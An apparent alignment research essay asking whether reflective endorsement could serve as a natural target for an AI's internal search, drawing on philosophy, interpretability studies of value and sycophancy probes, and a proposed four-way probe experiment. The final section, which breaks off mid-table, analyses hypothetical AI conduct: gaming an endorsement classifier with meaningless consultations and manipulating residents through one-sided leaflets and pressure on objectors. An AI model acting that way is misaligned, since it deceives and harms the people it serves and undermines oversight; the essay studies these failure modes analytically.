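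For reflective endorsement to be a natural abstraction, different runs of a person's reflection must reach the same endpoint. Ruth's year of ideal reflection is a separate run from the same starting point as her actual life, and usually nobody carries it out. Human writing records only one run per person, so a model trained on it could become excellent at detecting where people's views have settled and still have nothing from which to learn where Ruth's would settle under better conditions. Engineers could make her verdict definite by specifying every conversation of the year in order, but it would then depend on details that nobody had any reason to choose.

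Real reflection probably resembles both models in part. By almost any sensible route, Ruth will learn that her colleague, not her brother, told her employer about her illness, so her view of her brother has something like a hidden endpoint. How much her parents' lifts to hospital should count against their insults is more like the urn. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives an everyday example of this dependence on chance. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to begin a medical residency, so you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. Carlsmith worries that some of this dependence would remain under much more ideal conditions.

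### Whether full information would fix the endpoint

If path dependence comes from ignorance, the order in which Ruth learned things might stop mattering once she knew everything. Several philosophers, including Railton, have defined a person's good in terms of what she would want with full information. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable.

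*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post, asks whether four objections to ideal advisor theories also count against extrapolating one person's wishes for an AI. One, the "too many voices" objection, is that fully informed versions of the same person may disagree. If Ruth's outlook changes with age, a fully informed Ruth of thirty and a fully informed Ruth of fifty may give conflicting advice. Preferring one Ruth's advice seems arbitrary, combining the two requires a rule for trade-offs, and assuming that they agree requires an argument.

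Sobel objects that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can bias their experience of another. A fully informed Ruth would therefore have to live each possible life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life of quiet estrangement, together with a hundred other lives, may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive her mad.

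Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports a related objection that Sobel shares with the philosopher Connie Rosati. To compare how an event feels from two conflicting points of view, Ruth would have to occupy both at once, which is impossible. Rosati adds that an actual person may deny that her fully informed counterpart is really her. Rosati isn't sure how much this matters. If the informed Ruth still addresses the concerns that made the actual Ruth want a wider view, the actual Ruth has reason to listen.

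Sobel's remaining objection is that the informed self would think the actual one better off dead. This matters for determinacy because the judgement may depend on the order of experience. After living a perfect life, Ruth's informed self might see her ordinary life as a terrible loss, much as someone might see life after a severe brain injury. A commenter posting as Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, attributes this to the human habit of weighing losses about 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as gains. He points out that this habit already makes people's choices inconsistent, so any extrapolation would have to replace it with judgements of outcomes. That seems a good answer to Sobel's objection, but it also shows how much the designer of the extrapolation has to decide.

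He replies to the objections about experience with an example. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count that enthusiasm as a reason to give him heroin. So living a life doesn't always make someone the best judge of it. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper and the replies to it, reports a similar argument from a doctoral thesis by Anton Tupa, who thinks a judge can assess a life from facts about it without adopting its point of view. These replies make full information easier to imagine, but they don't make it decisive, because two versions of Ruth could know all the same facts about her parents and still weigh those facts differently.

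In Shemmer's example, a man's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion. The information permits the conversion but doesn't require it, so another equally informed version of him could have stayed as he was. Shemmer argues that if a theory defines a person's good as the output of a procedure, that procedure must have a determinate output, because the theory offers no other way to find out what is good for that person.

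### Settling for less than full information

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* answers Sobel by proposing a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of Ruth, starting at different times and developing along different paths, and some of them would then vote and make trades. No member has to live every life, so the amnesia is unnecessary, and voting combines the voices. According to the paper, this avoids three of the four objections, but not the worry about being better off dead. The paper concedes that no member would have all the relevant experience, and that choosing members at random could produce a parliament of the mad. A commenter asks why a parliament should be acceptable for deciding between versions of one person when people don't accept it as the final answer to conflicts between persons. The parliament always reaches a verdict, but if the versions are like separate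 runs of the urn, that verdict depends on the selection and voting rules.

The same post distinguishes a theory of what is good for Ruth from a method for helping an AI learn what is good for her. A method can be useful without being perfect. *Against utilitarianism* similarly rejects the demand that a procedure for judging lives never err, because any moral system could face a case it can't compute. It also quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy's suggestion that a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape Sobel's criticisms. These replies work well for the hidden endpoint, where an estimate of 0.75 is nearly right. The urn has no single number to approximate, so a modest procedure has the same difficulty there as an ambitious one.

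Shemmer develops a limited idealisation that is more determinate. The informed self may recommend only desires that the actual person could rationally adopt on hearing the recommendation, and must justify them in a way that she, or someone she has reason to trust, could follow. If a man is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin, his informed self can tell him to stop, because he already wants to live. If he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, his informed self can't justify telling him to want vanilla, even if that self has tasted both and prefers vanilla. By the same rule, Ruth's adviser could tell her that her brother is innocent, but couldn't recommend Sunday lunches with her parents just because the adviser had come to enjoy them.

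This rule removes much of the path dependence by excluding the new tastes and loyalties that make routes diverge. But it leaves very little beyond informed preference, which corrects Ruth's facts and her reasoning about means. Shemmer concludes that the result falls short of what people ordinarily mean by well-being. The rule would also exclude most of the ways people hope reflection will improve them.

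### Who chooses the process

Carlsmith's main concern is how to tell a good process of reflection from a bad one without already knowing which verdicts are right. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that maximises paperclips. If Clippy's goal is written in a slot inside it, its builders can make it cleverer without changing the goal. They can also read the goal directly, so they don't need to idealise Clippy to find out what it values. People don't seem to have such a slot. Their values come out of the process of reflection, so nobody can require that process to leave those values unchanged.

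He considers three ways to choose the process. One is to look for one that is supported by the facts alone, such as giving Ruth full information. But facts alone don't determine how far she should trust her intuitions about particular cases when they conflict with a simple principle. Scientists can favour simplicity because simple theories have often turned out to be true, but that justification doesn't apply to Ruth's values if there is no independent truth about them.

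Another option is to use the process Ruth currently prefers. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about her parents, and her choice might depend on something as irrelevant as the weather. This option also makes her present views about reflection immune to criticism, yet she would reasonably doubt her preferred process if it told her to abandon her grandmother.

The last option is to use the process that an idealised Ruth would choose, which is circular unless someone has already said how to idealise her. Requiring a process to approve of itself doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing for producing more paperclips. Adding checks doesn't provide a stopping point either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with more copies checking every step, then asks why not use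 a hundred copies and a billion years.

The stakes rise with the amount of idealisation. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who asks him to give up a world of happy puppies for one full of tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human can understand. The descendant says that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same idealisation, but he can't tell from that whether the process gave his descendant insight or merely changed what the descendant wanted.

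A reader of the essay suggests taking small steps, each of which the person at the previous stage would endorse. This is sensible protection against obvious disasters, since Ruth can endorse sleeping before she decides anything, but it doesn't guarantee a single endpoint. In the urn model, each new thought could seem reasonable to Ruth after the previous ones, and she could still end up anywhere. The reader accepts that after the most urgent improvements, hard questions remain about which kinds of idealisation are best.

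Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the selves they would become, and must also create themselves, often now. If he is right, some questions have no answer for the assistant to forecast until Ruth decides, because her decision helps determine the answer.

### Agreement between people

Even if each person had a single endpoint, a town would need those endpoints to be close together. In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider an ambitious form of convergence, which they call WAM-convergence, for widespread, accurate and motivational. Given reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to see correctly which futures are good and be significantly motivated to bring them about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely.

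People already agree widely about health, wealth and autonomy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't find this very encouraging. These things help with almost any aim, so people with different values can all want them. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences will both fund hospitals. With enough technology, the first might prefer a life of undifferentiated bliss with few preferences left, which the second would regard as a loss.

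They also note that no one has done much moral reflection so far. They compare reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but this gives little reason to think they will be close after a hundred miles. The comparison is persuasive only if nothing pulls the walkers together. Suppose each person's view takes a random step of typical size 1 every month. Views will typically be 1.41 from where they started after two months and 10 away after a hundred. Now add a pull towards a shared endpoint that closes a fifth of the gap each month. If people start at the endpoint, they will typically be 1.28 away from it after two months but only 1.67 away after a hundred. The two processes produce similar spreads early on, so agreement after brief reflection is weak evidence of which one is at work.

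MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection pulls people strongly toward the same endpoint, for reasons that depend on whether there is an objective moral truth. If there is one, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the truth may seem so alien to them that they don't want to act on it. For example, someone who suspects that endless reflection would leave him unable to justify spending money on his partner's birthday may buy a present anyway.

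If there is no such truth, they expect free parameters to prevent people from converging. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total pleasure, and still disagree about what pleasure is, which brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Other theories leave further choices open, such as how to trade welfare against beauty. People also differ in how much weight they give to consistency when they reflect, and in how far they are willing to move from their present views. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and obvious errors of reasoning, but the people they advised would still start from different values and could endorse different ways of reflecting.

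Suppose, for illustration, that a good future depends on twenty independent questions and that any two people would agree on each with a probability of 0.9. They would agree on 18 of the 20 on average, but on all 20 only 12 per cent of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse require something close to full agreement because they assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. A town deciding whether to drain its river meadows needs only for most residents to reach the same verdict on that question, without the accuracy and motivation that WAM-convergence also requires. Their argument is therefore strong against the hope that reflection would give humanity one detailed plan, but much weaker against the hope that it would settle many particular questions.

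Their discussion also bears on natural abstractions. They think shared human preferences are too weak to make people converge on precise views. If people did converge, the cause would more likely be something aliens and AIs could also respond to, such as very strong arguments or the nature of good experiences. They therefore consider it less plausible that humans would converge on precise ideals with one another but not with other minds. This doesn't rule out shared human verdicts on coarser questions, for which common needs and feelings may be enough.

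### What would count as evidence

History offers some evidence of convergence, but it is ambiguous. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, according to which industrialising societies tend to move from traditional towards secular values, and later from valuing survival towards valuing self-expression. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several explanations that don't involve better reflection. Liberal values may have spread through contingent historical events, industrial economies may have favoured them, or trade may have rewarded conformity. Their example is the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A survey taken before and after would show a large and lasting convergence with the rest of the country, but that would not be evidence that reflection caused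 it.

Deliberation among volunteers avoids some of these problems, but a study would have to compare separate groups. If twenty residents discuss the high street and their views move closer together, they may have responded to the same good arguments or followed whoever spoke first. Organisers could assign residents at random to many groups, give every group the same facts in a different order, and keep the groups apart. If there were a hidden endpoint, groups whose averages began 0.3 apart would be only 0.03 apart after ten steps. If each group behaved like an urn with one red and one blue ball, the groups would begin with identical averages and spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.26 after ten draws. Members' views would become more settled in both cases, so only a comparison between groups could distinguish them.

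Secret ballots would help separate real changes of mind from the wish to fit in, and a second vote months later would show whether the changes lasted. Even then, the results would cover only a few days or months of discussion among people much as they are now. That would make them good evidence about modest reflection of the kind in Ruth's year, but poor evidence about what Carlsmith's galaxy-sized descendant would endorse.

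### The verdicts that most routes share

A procedure can give definite answers to some questions without having a single endpoint. In the comments under *Against utilitarianism*, a reader compares Alice, who spends her only day of life reading a good book, with Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Alice's life is clearly better. Another commenter replies that recognising one computer program that halts doesn't solve the general problem of telling which programs halt. Both are right, because many pairs of lives can be clearly ranked even if not every pair can.

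Carlsmith makes the same allowance for idealised selves. The selves he might plausibly become may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any would want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake by the standards of nearly all of them if he did either. A procedure that kept only the verdicts shared by nearly all of a person's idealised selves would rule out Ruth's poisoning her parents, and probably also her punishing her brother for something he didn't do.

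The urn can represent this if it starts unevenly. Suppose half of all people start with eight red balls and two blue, and the other half with two red and eight blue. A person who starts with more red will end with more red in 98 per cent of runs. Seeing where a single run ended therefore leaves at most 0.14 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about which way the person leaned at the start. Given the lean, separate runs by the same person are independent. The lean is therefore close to being a natural latent across runs, and so is the verdict on which side should prevail, since the two almost always match. The exact share of red in the limit is not, because it varies too much between runs. For someone who starts with eight red balls, it falls between 0.57 and 0.96 in nine runs out of ten, and an observer who already knows the starting balls can't use the limit of one run to predict the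 next.

The remaining answers can be treated as a range. Another commenter on *Against utilitarianism* points out that a good definition of baldness shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by one hair, and suggests that a theory of well-being may be vague in the same way. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable for that person. This answers the objection that an account of value must rank everything. It is less helpful to an assistant that has to choose between two messages, since both may fall within the range.

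Engineers must also decide which routes to include and how many of them have to agree. Few verdicts will survive if the routes include years that Ruth spends with a manipulative friend, and too many will survive if they include only years that her mother would approve of. If every route had to agree, a single strange year could rule out any verdict, while requiring only a bare majority would make a close division look like a settled view. Engineers can test how much these choices matter by varying them, and a verdict that survives most reasonable variations depends less on the engineers' own preferences.

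A model could therefore have a natural concept of what Ruth would endorse on questions where most reasonable routes of reflection agree, but not on every question. Her brother's innocence would probably affect her verdict on almost any route. Whether the break from her parents should last six months or a year may depend on which friend she speaks to in January, so even a perfect model of Ruth would predict two different answers.

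## What has been found inside trained models

Only experiments can show whether any trained model has a concept of what Ruth would endorse, and literature searches found no study that looks inside a model for reflective endorsement itself. The available evidence comes from research on related questions: whether separately trained models represent the world alike, whether engineers can find concepts of value and approval in them, how well models forecast people's changes of mind, and whether models plan towards a goal that someone could change.

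### How alike separately trained models are

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data. Researchers test it by giving two models the same inputs and comparing their internal activity. Some measures compare the overall arrangement of the inputs in the two models, while others compare only each input's nearest neighbours.

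How similar trained models appear depends heavily on the measure used. Raw similarity scores can rise merely because the models are larger or because researchers combine results from many layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from scrambled data. According to a summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared after the correction, but larger models still agreed more about which inputs are nearest neighbours, though not about how close those neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain these conflicting results by showing that the measures test stricter and looser kinds of agreement. They add that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds independently trained models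 reliably reach.

Agreement between models about which concepts are neighbours is encouraging for ordinary concepts, but it is little evidence that models distinguish "what Ruth wants" from "what Ruth would want on reflection" in the same way. The two are presumably close neighbours in any model that represents both, so two models could agree about that and still distinguish them differently, or not at all.

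Some of the resemblance must also come from the models' shared design rather than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models, filled with random numbers, resembled one another more than trained ones did, with an average similarity of 0.864 against 0.612. I would not rely much on the exact figures, because they come from centred kernel alignment, one of the measures whose trend disappeared under correction.

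Shared human data is the other possible explanation. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models. In three of them, concepts on the same topic reliably clustered together, as "nurse" and "ward" might. Only one model, Mistral, did the same for true synonyms in disguised wording. Models would show this pattern if they had mostly learned which words appear together in human writing, but the study does not establish whether this is the cause.

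Retargeting could still work if the models converge because they were trained on human data. These results make it more likely that models share the everyday concepts that engineers could combine into the bare idea of reflective endorsement. They don't show whether models represent how people revise their views or what verdicts people would reach.

### Value concepts, approval and sycophancy

Researchers look for a concept with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the concept is present. To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, they can steer the model, which means adding a pattern to its internal activity, and see how the output changes.

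Both methods work well for fixed value concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 14 models along directions for five moral foundations, which are broad groups of moral concerns such as care and loyalty. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire shifted almost in proportion to the steering strength. Their political leanings and answers to a separate values questionnaire also shifted in the directions that moral psychology predicts.

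Successful steering doesn't prove that engineers have found the right concept. *Steering Geometry* (2026) used 26,000 samples covering 20 human values from Schwartz's theory, which specifies which values go together and which conflict. Steering directions derived from how the model's activity is distributed across examples matched the theory's arrangement moderately well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.51. Directions found by searching for whatever produces the desired behaviour steered about as effectively but showed little relation to the theory. An engineer who chose a direction only because it made the model talk more about fairness might therefore install something that produces only such talk.

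Abstract judgements may also be harder to change than concrete ones. *BACH-V* (2026) found that probes for a value transferred between abstract statements and concrete descriptions. Steering changed the models' judgements of concrete text, but had no significant effect when both the probe and the text were abstract. The bare idea of reflective endorsement is abstract, so a probe might detect it where steering has no effect.

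The well-studied concept nearest to surface approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Probes detect it easily, but so do classifiers that don't use the model's internals. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes with a classifier given only the words of the reply, scoring both by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random honest one. On Gemma-3-12B, the words-only classifier scored 0.91 for opinions and 0.97 for facts, and the probes added only 0.01 to 0.03. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.84 and 0.88, and the probes added 0.03 to 0.08.

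The advantage of probing a model's internals over reading the text varies between model families. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) made a similar comparison on four models. The probe beat the text by about 15 percentage points in a Llama model but did worse than the text in Falcon-H1R. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives better evidence of an internal state. It trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B to tell several modes of sycophancy apart. After the experimenters removed the instructions telling the model which character to play, a newly trained probe still beat chance on unseen cases at every layer they tested. But sycophancy is a model's own behavior. A model could flatter Ruth out of habit without predicting how she will react, so even a good sycophancy probe is only indirect evidence that the model has a concept of her approval.

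None of these studies separates what a person likes now from what that person would endorse later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) traces how Qwen3-4B, a small language model, represents its own preference between sooner and later benefits, not a person's. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formally defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when judging it by the preferences she has at a fixed later time. Experimenters could measure this by waiting until then, but they would learn what she actually thinks at that time, and she might have changed her mind because she was tired of arguing.

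*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) provides some evidence that the distinction matters to users. Participants compared ordinary replies with replies from models further trained to act less like an oracle on personal questions. The results suggest that models currently serve people's immediate preferences and may serve their long-term goals less well. This finding is about output, so a model might still represent both the preferences and the goals but have learned in training to act on only one.

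Research on model internals gives strong evidence that trained models represent fixed value concepts and moderate evidence that they represent surface approval. The evidence for the idea of reflective endorsement itself is only that some likely components are present.

### Predicting changes of mind

A model with a working account of how people revise their views should be able to predict those revisions more accurately than a forecast that nobody changes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, moved to the other side of the scale in only 8.1 per cent of cases. Commonly used methods of simulating respondents with one language model produced switches in 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of cases, although nothing had happened to the simulated respondents between the two answers.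 A method designed to correct this excess switching reduced the figure to 7.4 per cent.

Language models do best at forecasting averages. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that by 2024, GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average effects found in survey experiments. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) extends the result to economic interventions, with small errors across 3,068 forecasts based on 39 papers. So a model may forecast fairly well how much a leaflet about flooding would shift the town's average opinion.

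Individual people's responses are harder to predict. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested predictions of people's responses in a climate experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100. A simple regression on demographic data was off by 22.96 points on average, and three language models were off by 24.25 to 26.11. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants in the same experiment. The language models had no such examples, and their general knowledge of people did not make up for the missing data.

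Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether language models could simulate how individual people change their minds. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three comments on each. Six language models then played each participant, with the participant's profile and initial view in the prompt. The models' average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. People usually kept their view but moved a long way when they did move, whereas the models moved more often and by less. The models' rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no relation to the participants' rankings.

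A forecast that participants' views wouldn't change would have had an average error equal to the average distance they moved. Pohl and colleagues' main text doesn't compare the models with that forecast, so the errors alone can't show that the models had learned anything about revision. When the models also had to guess the initial views, none of the six reproduced the final ones.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses data from an internet forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and mark any reply that changes their view. It takes 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that changed the poster's mind and one that did not. The baseline of always predicting "no change" would be wrong half the time on these pairs. Eight language models, each playing the poster, were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, so they had learned something about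 persuasion, but not much. On the forum itself, where presumably few replies change anyone's mind, the baseline would be far harder to beat.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another much more than with the human authors. People were more open to replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Separately trained models may thus converge on the same wrong account of what persuades people.

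#### A real deliberation

Deliberation is closer to ideal reflection than a few comments on a forum are. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares models with a citizens' panel that met in South Korea in 2017 to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Each of six models played 498 characters based on the records of real respondents. The characters were given short summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who took a side.

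| Forecast of the panel's final view | In favour of resuming | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 59.2 | – |
| No change from the first survey | 57.0 | 2.2 |
| Best model, told each respondent's first answer | 53.8 | 5.4 |
| Best model, without that answer | 49.1 | 10.1 |
| Worst model, without that answer | 30.6 | 28.6 |

Most of the improvement in the third row came from characters who simply stuck with the answer they had been given.

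Although the percentage was stable, the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent. If we count "undecided" as an answer, a forecast of no change puts about 32 per cent of the panel in the wrong group. The simulated debates misplaced 13 to 29 per cent, so all six models beat the baseline on this measure. But a crude forecast that assumes everyone undecided will split in the same proportions as the rest does better still, misplacing less than 4 per cent.

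The simulated characters also changed their minds for odd reasons. When they spoke without seeing anyone else's remarks, they ended within 9 points of where the debates ended. When they were given an argument against their position, 81 to 93 per cent switched sides if it was labelled as their own previous turn, compared with 10 to 57 per cent if it was labelled as another participant's. A model that revises a character's views in this way is a poor guide to what Ruth would think after hearing her parents' side.

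Two other studies of simulated groups suggest the same. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reviewed 1,980 runs on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The simulated groups started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human groups. Discussion then moved their views further apart, whereas it usually brings people's views closer together. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that a simulated group's consensus often matches the answer the underlying model gives when asked directly, so an engineer who simulates the town's deliberation may mostly be getting the model's own answer.

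These failures are limited evidence. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the real panel had three days with experts and moderators. A model might also understand revision better than its role-play suggests. Predicting no change will not always work so well either. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinion fairly often shifts substantially in deliberative polls, which survey a representative group before and after discussion. Even an accurate forecast of the average would not identify the residents who changed their minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which studies opinion change in deliberation using a measure that compares rankings, argues that many mathematical models of the process fail to explain how opinions mix.

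The forecasts of averages are some evidence that models can predict a population's verdicts after people receive a modest amount of new information. They are only weak evidence that the models contain a working representation of how individuals revise their verdicts, and no evidence about the verdicts people would reach after ideal reflection.

### Internal planning and its goal

Retargeting requires a model to contain a search as well as a concept to point it at. The clearest early evidence of such a search came from Leela, a chess program whose central network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the network as having 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, replacing the network's activity at single squares with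 activity from an altered position. Replacing it at squares that mattered only for later moves in the best line had unusually large effects on the network's choice of first move, which showed that the network was looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which summarises this work, argues that learned habits can override the look-ahead. If that also happens in other models, engineers could change a search's goal and find that the search doesn't control the output.

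Researchers have gone further with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find where an agent represented the paths it planned for itself and the boxes. When the experimenters wrote a worse plan into the agent's activity, the agent carried it out. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes found, but the edit changed only the route, not the aim of getting boxes onto the marked squares. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the parts of another Sokoban network in detail, including units that become active on squares from which the player will soon move up. It presents identifying and correcting a model's goal as a hope for later research.

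In language models, the evidence mostly concerns short plans. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about future words that a probe can detect from information that drives the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the stricter standard, that the information must drive the output, to five Qwen-3 models. To finish "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must produce "an" before it reaches "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently, and they contained features that represented the coming word and promoted "an". When writing rhymes, even the large models kept track of the rhyme but did not work backwards from it to construct the line.

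*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) finds more structured plans in coding tasks. The experimenters could use certain components, which the paper calls goal heads, to put the model's next sub-goal into words, such as merging two halves of a sorted list, several tokens before the model began writing the code for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest to finding a model's final goal. It placed GPT-OSS-20B in a simple grid and found that the model's activity encoded the location of the square it had to reach, but simple patching did not reliably change where the model went.

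These experiments make internal planning credible, and in Sokoban they show that researchers can edit a plan. But none of them replaces a search's outermost goal with another of the model's own concepts, which Wentworth's proposal requires, and moving a target square on a map is a much simpler change than installing "what Ruth would endorse". The evidence concerns the machinery that would use the concept, so it doesn't support the bare idea, the model of revision or the verdicts.

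### A test with four kinds of case

An experiment could show much more clearly than the existing ones do whether a model separates reflective endorsement from surface approval. It would need four kinds of cases, which these replies to Ruth illustrate.

| | Endorsed after reflection | Not endorsed after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Approved now | Help her explain to her parents how their remarks hurt | Write a cruel message to her brother |
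| Not approved now | Suggest she check who told her employer about her illness | Tell her that her illness is her own fault |

Ordinary data contains too few cases in which approval and reflective endorsement differ to show which of them a probe has detected. Suppose that, of 100 labelled replies, 55 are approved and endorsed, 40 are neither, 3 are only approved and 2 are only endorsed. A probe that detects only approval will match the endorsement labels in 95 cases. An engineer might conclude from this score that she had found reflective endorsement, and then give a planner a target with errors that the planner could exploit. On a balanced set with 25 replies of each kind, the same probe would score 50 per cent.

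At 3 in every 100, balancing the set by sampling would take about 3,300 labelled cases to collect 100 replies that are only approved. It would be easier to write the rare cases deliberately. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) offers a possible start, with 250 scenarios in which a person's immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal. However, GPT-4o wrote these conflicts, so it decided what each person ultimately wants without anyone having reflected.

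Real labels should come from people who judge a reply immediately and again after a stated process, such as a week with the correct facts and the other side's arguments. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews evidence that immediate and later judgements can differ systematically, because immediate ones rely on cues such as fluency and later ones can take account of consequences. The labels will be noisy. If 8.1 per cent of answers switch sides without any reflection, about 8 of the 95 genuine agreements will look like changes of mind, which is more than the 5 genuine differences. Asking three times on each occasion and taking the majority answer would reduce the false changes to about one, if the errors were independent. People remember their answers, so the experiment also needs a comparison group that waits a week without the new material.

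The experimenters would then train a probe to detect endorsement on three of the four kinds of case and test it on the fourth. If they hold out the replies that are approved but not endorsed, every approved reply in the training data is also endorsed. With equal numbers of each kind, a probe that actually detects approval would get two thirds of the training cases right and all the held-out cases wrong. If they hold out the replies that are both approved and endorsed, a probe that detects disapproval would get the same scores. A probe that passes with each kind held out in turn can't be relying on approval or disapproval alone.

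The probe could still be relying on something else, such as the word "regret", so a classifier that sees only the text should be tested the same way, on topics absent from training. In some cases, endorsement and welfare should also conflict, as when Ruth takes taxis to hospital so that she needn't depend on her parents. The experiment should cover several model families, since the sycophancy probes varied so much between them. A failure would be less informative than a success, because a model might represent endorsement in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

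If a probe passed, the experimenters would next strengthen the representation it found while the model drafted a plan for helping Ruth. The plan should move from the cruel message towards checking the facts, and a random change of the same size should not have that effect. The model's forecast of how Ruth will react tonight should stay the same. If the forecast changed too, the experimenters would have altered how much the model expects her to approve, as well as how much it expects her to endorse the plan.

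Further variations could show which of the three things the model has. With only the bare idea, it could recognise endorsement in a story that states what a character later came to think. To test for a model of revision, experimenters could change only the process, for instance by letting Ruth hear her parents' side in one version but not the other. If the model has one, the representation should shift in the cases where real people's verdicts shift, whereas a stored conclusion would stay the same. Testing the verdicts requires questions that groups of people deliberated on only after the model's training ended, so that it could not have read the results.

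## What a search pointed at reflective endorsement would do

Suppose the experiments succeed, and engineers find a representation of reflective endorsement in the town's AI and connect the search to it. The AI's behavior would then depend on exactly what they connected, because "find plans the residents would endorse on reflection" could mean three different things.

### Three readings of the pointer

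On the classifier reading, the search looks for plans that most strongly activate the model's representation of endorsement. On the verdict reading, it looks for plans that real people will favour afterwards. On the inquiry reading, the AI treats the outcome of a specified process of reflection as an unknown fact, investigates it, and acts on its best estimate.

An engineer who makes the search score plans directly by the pattern that a probe detects gets the classifier reading. The pattern may be reliable for plans like those the model learned from, but a search can produce plans unlike any of them. Perhaps the residents' considered verdicts usually favour plans that came out of public consultations, and the representation has learned that correlation. The search could then raise a plan's score by adding forty consultations whose results nobody reads. It wouldn't have to deceive any residents,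 because the score depends only on activity inside the model.

The verdict reading gives the AI a reason to influence the residents themselves. The AI could win approval for a car-free high street by making the street pleasant, but also by flooding the town with one-sided leaflets or by making life so difficult for shopkeepers who object that they move away.

Only the inquiry reading gives the AI a reason to learn what people would think without changing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI sees a 60 per cent chance that the residents would endorse closing the high street to cars if they started from their present views and reflected for a year. Closing it scores +1 if the verdict is favourable and −1 if it isn't, and leaving it open scores 0. Left alone, the real residents would reach the same verdict as the idealised ones. A persuasion campaign would get the real residents to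 endorse the closure 95 per cent of the time. A trial closure lowers the score by 0.1 and indicates the right verdict nine times out of ten.

| Action | Verdict reading | Inquiry reading |
|---|---|---|
| Close the street at once | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Run the campaign, then close it | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Hold the trial, then decide | 0.40 | 0.40 |

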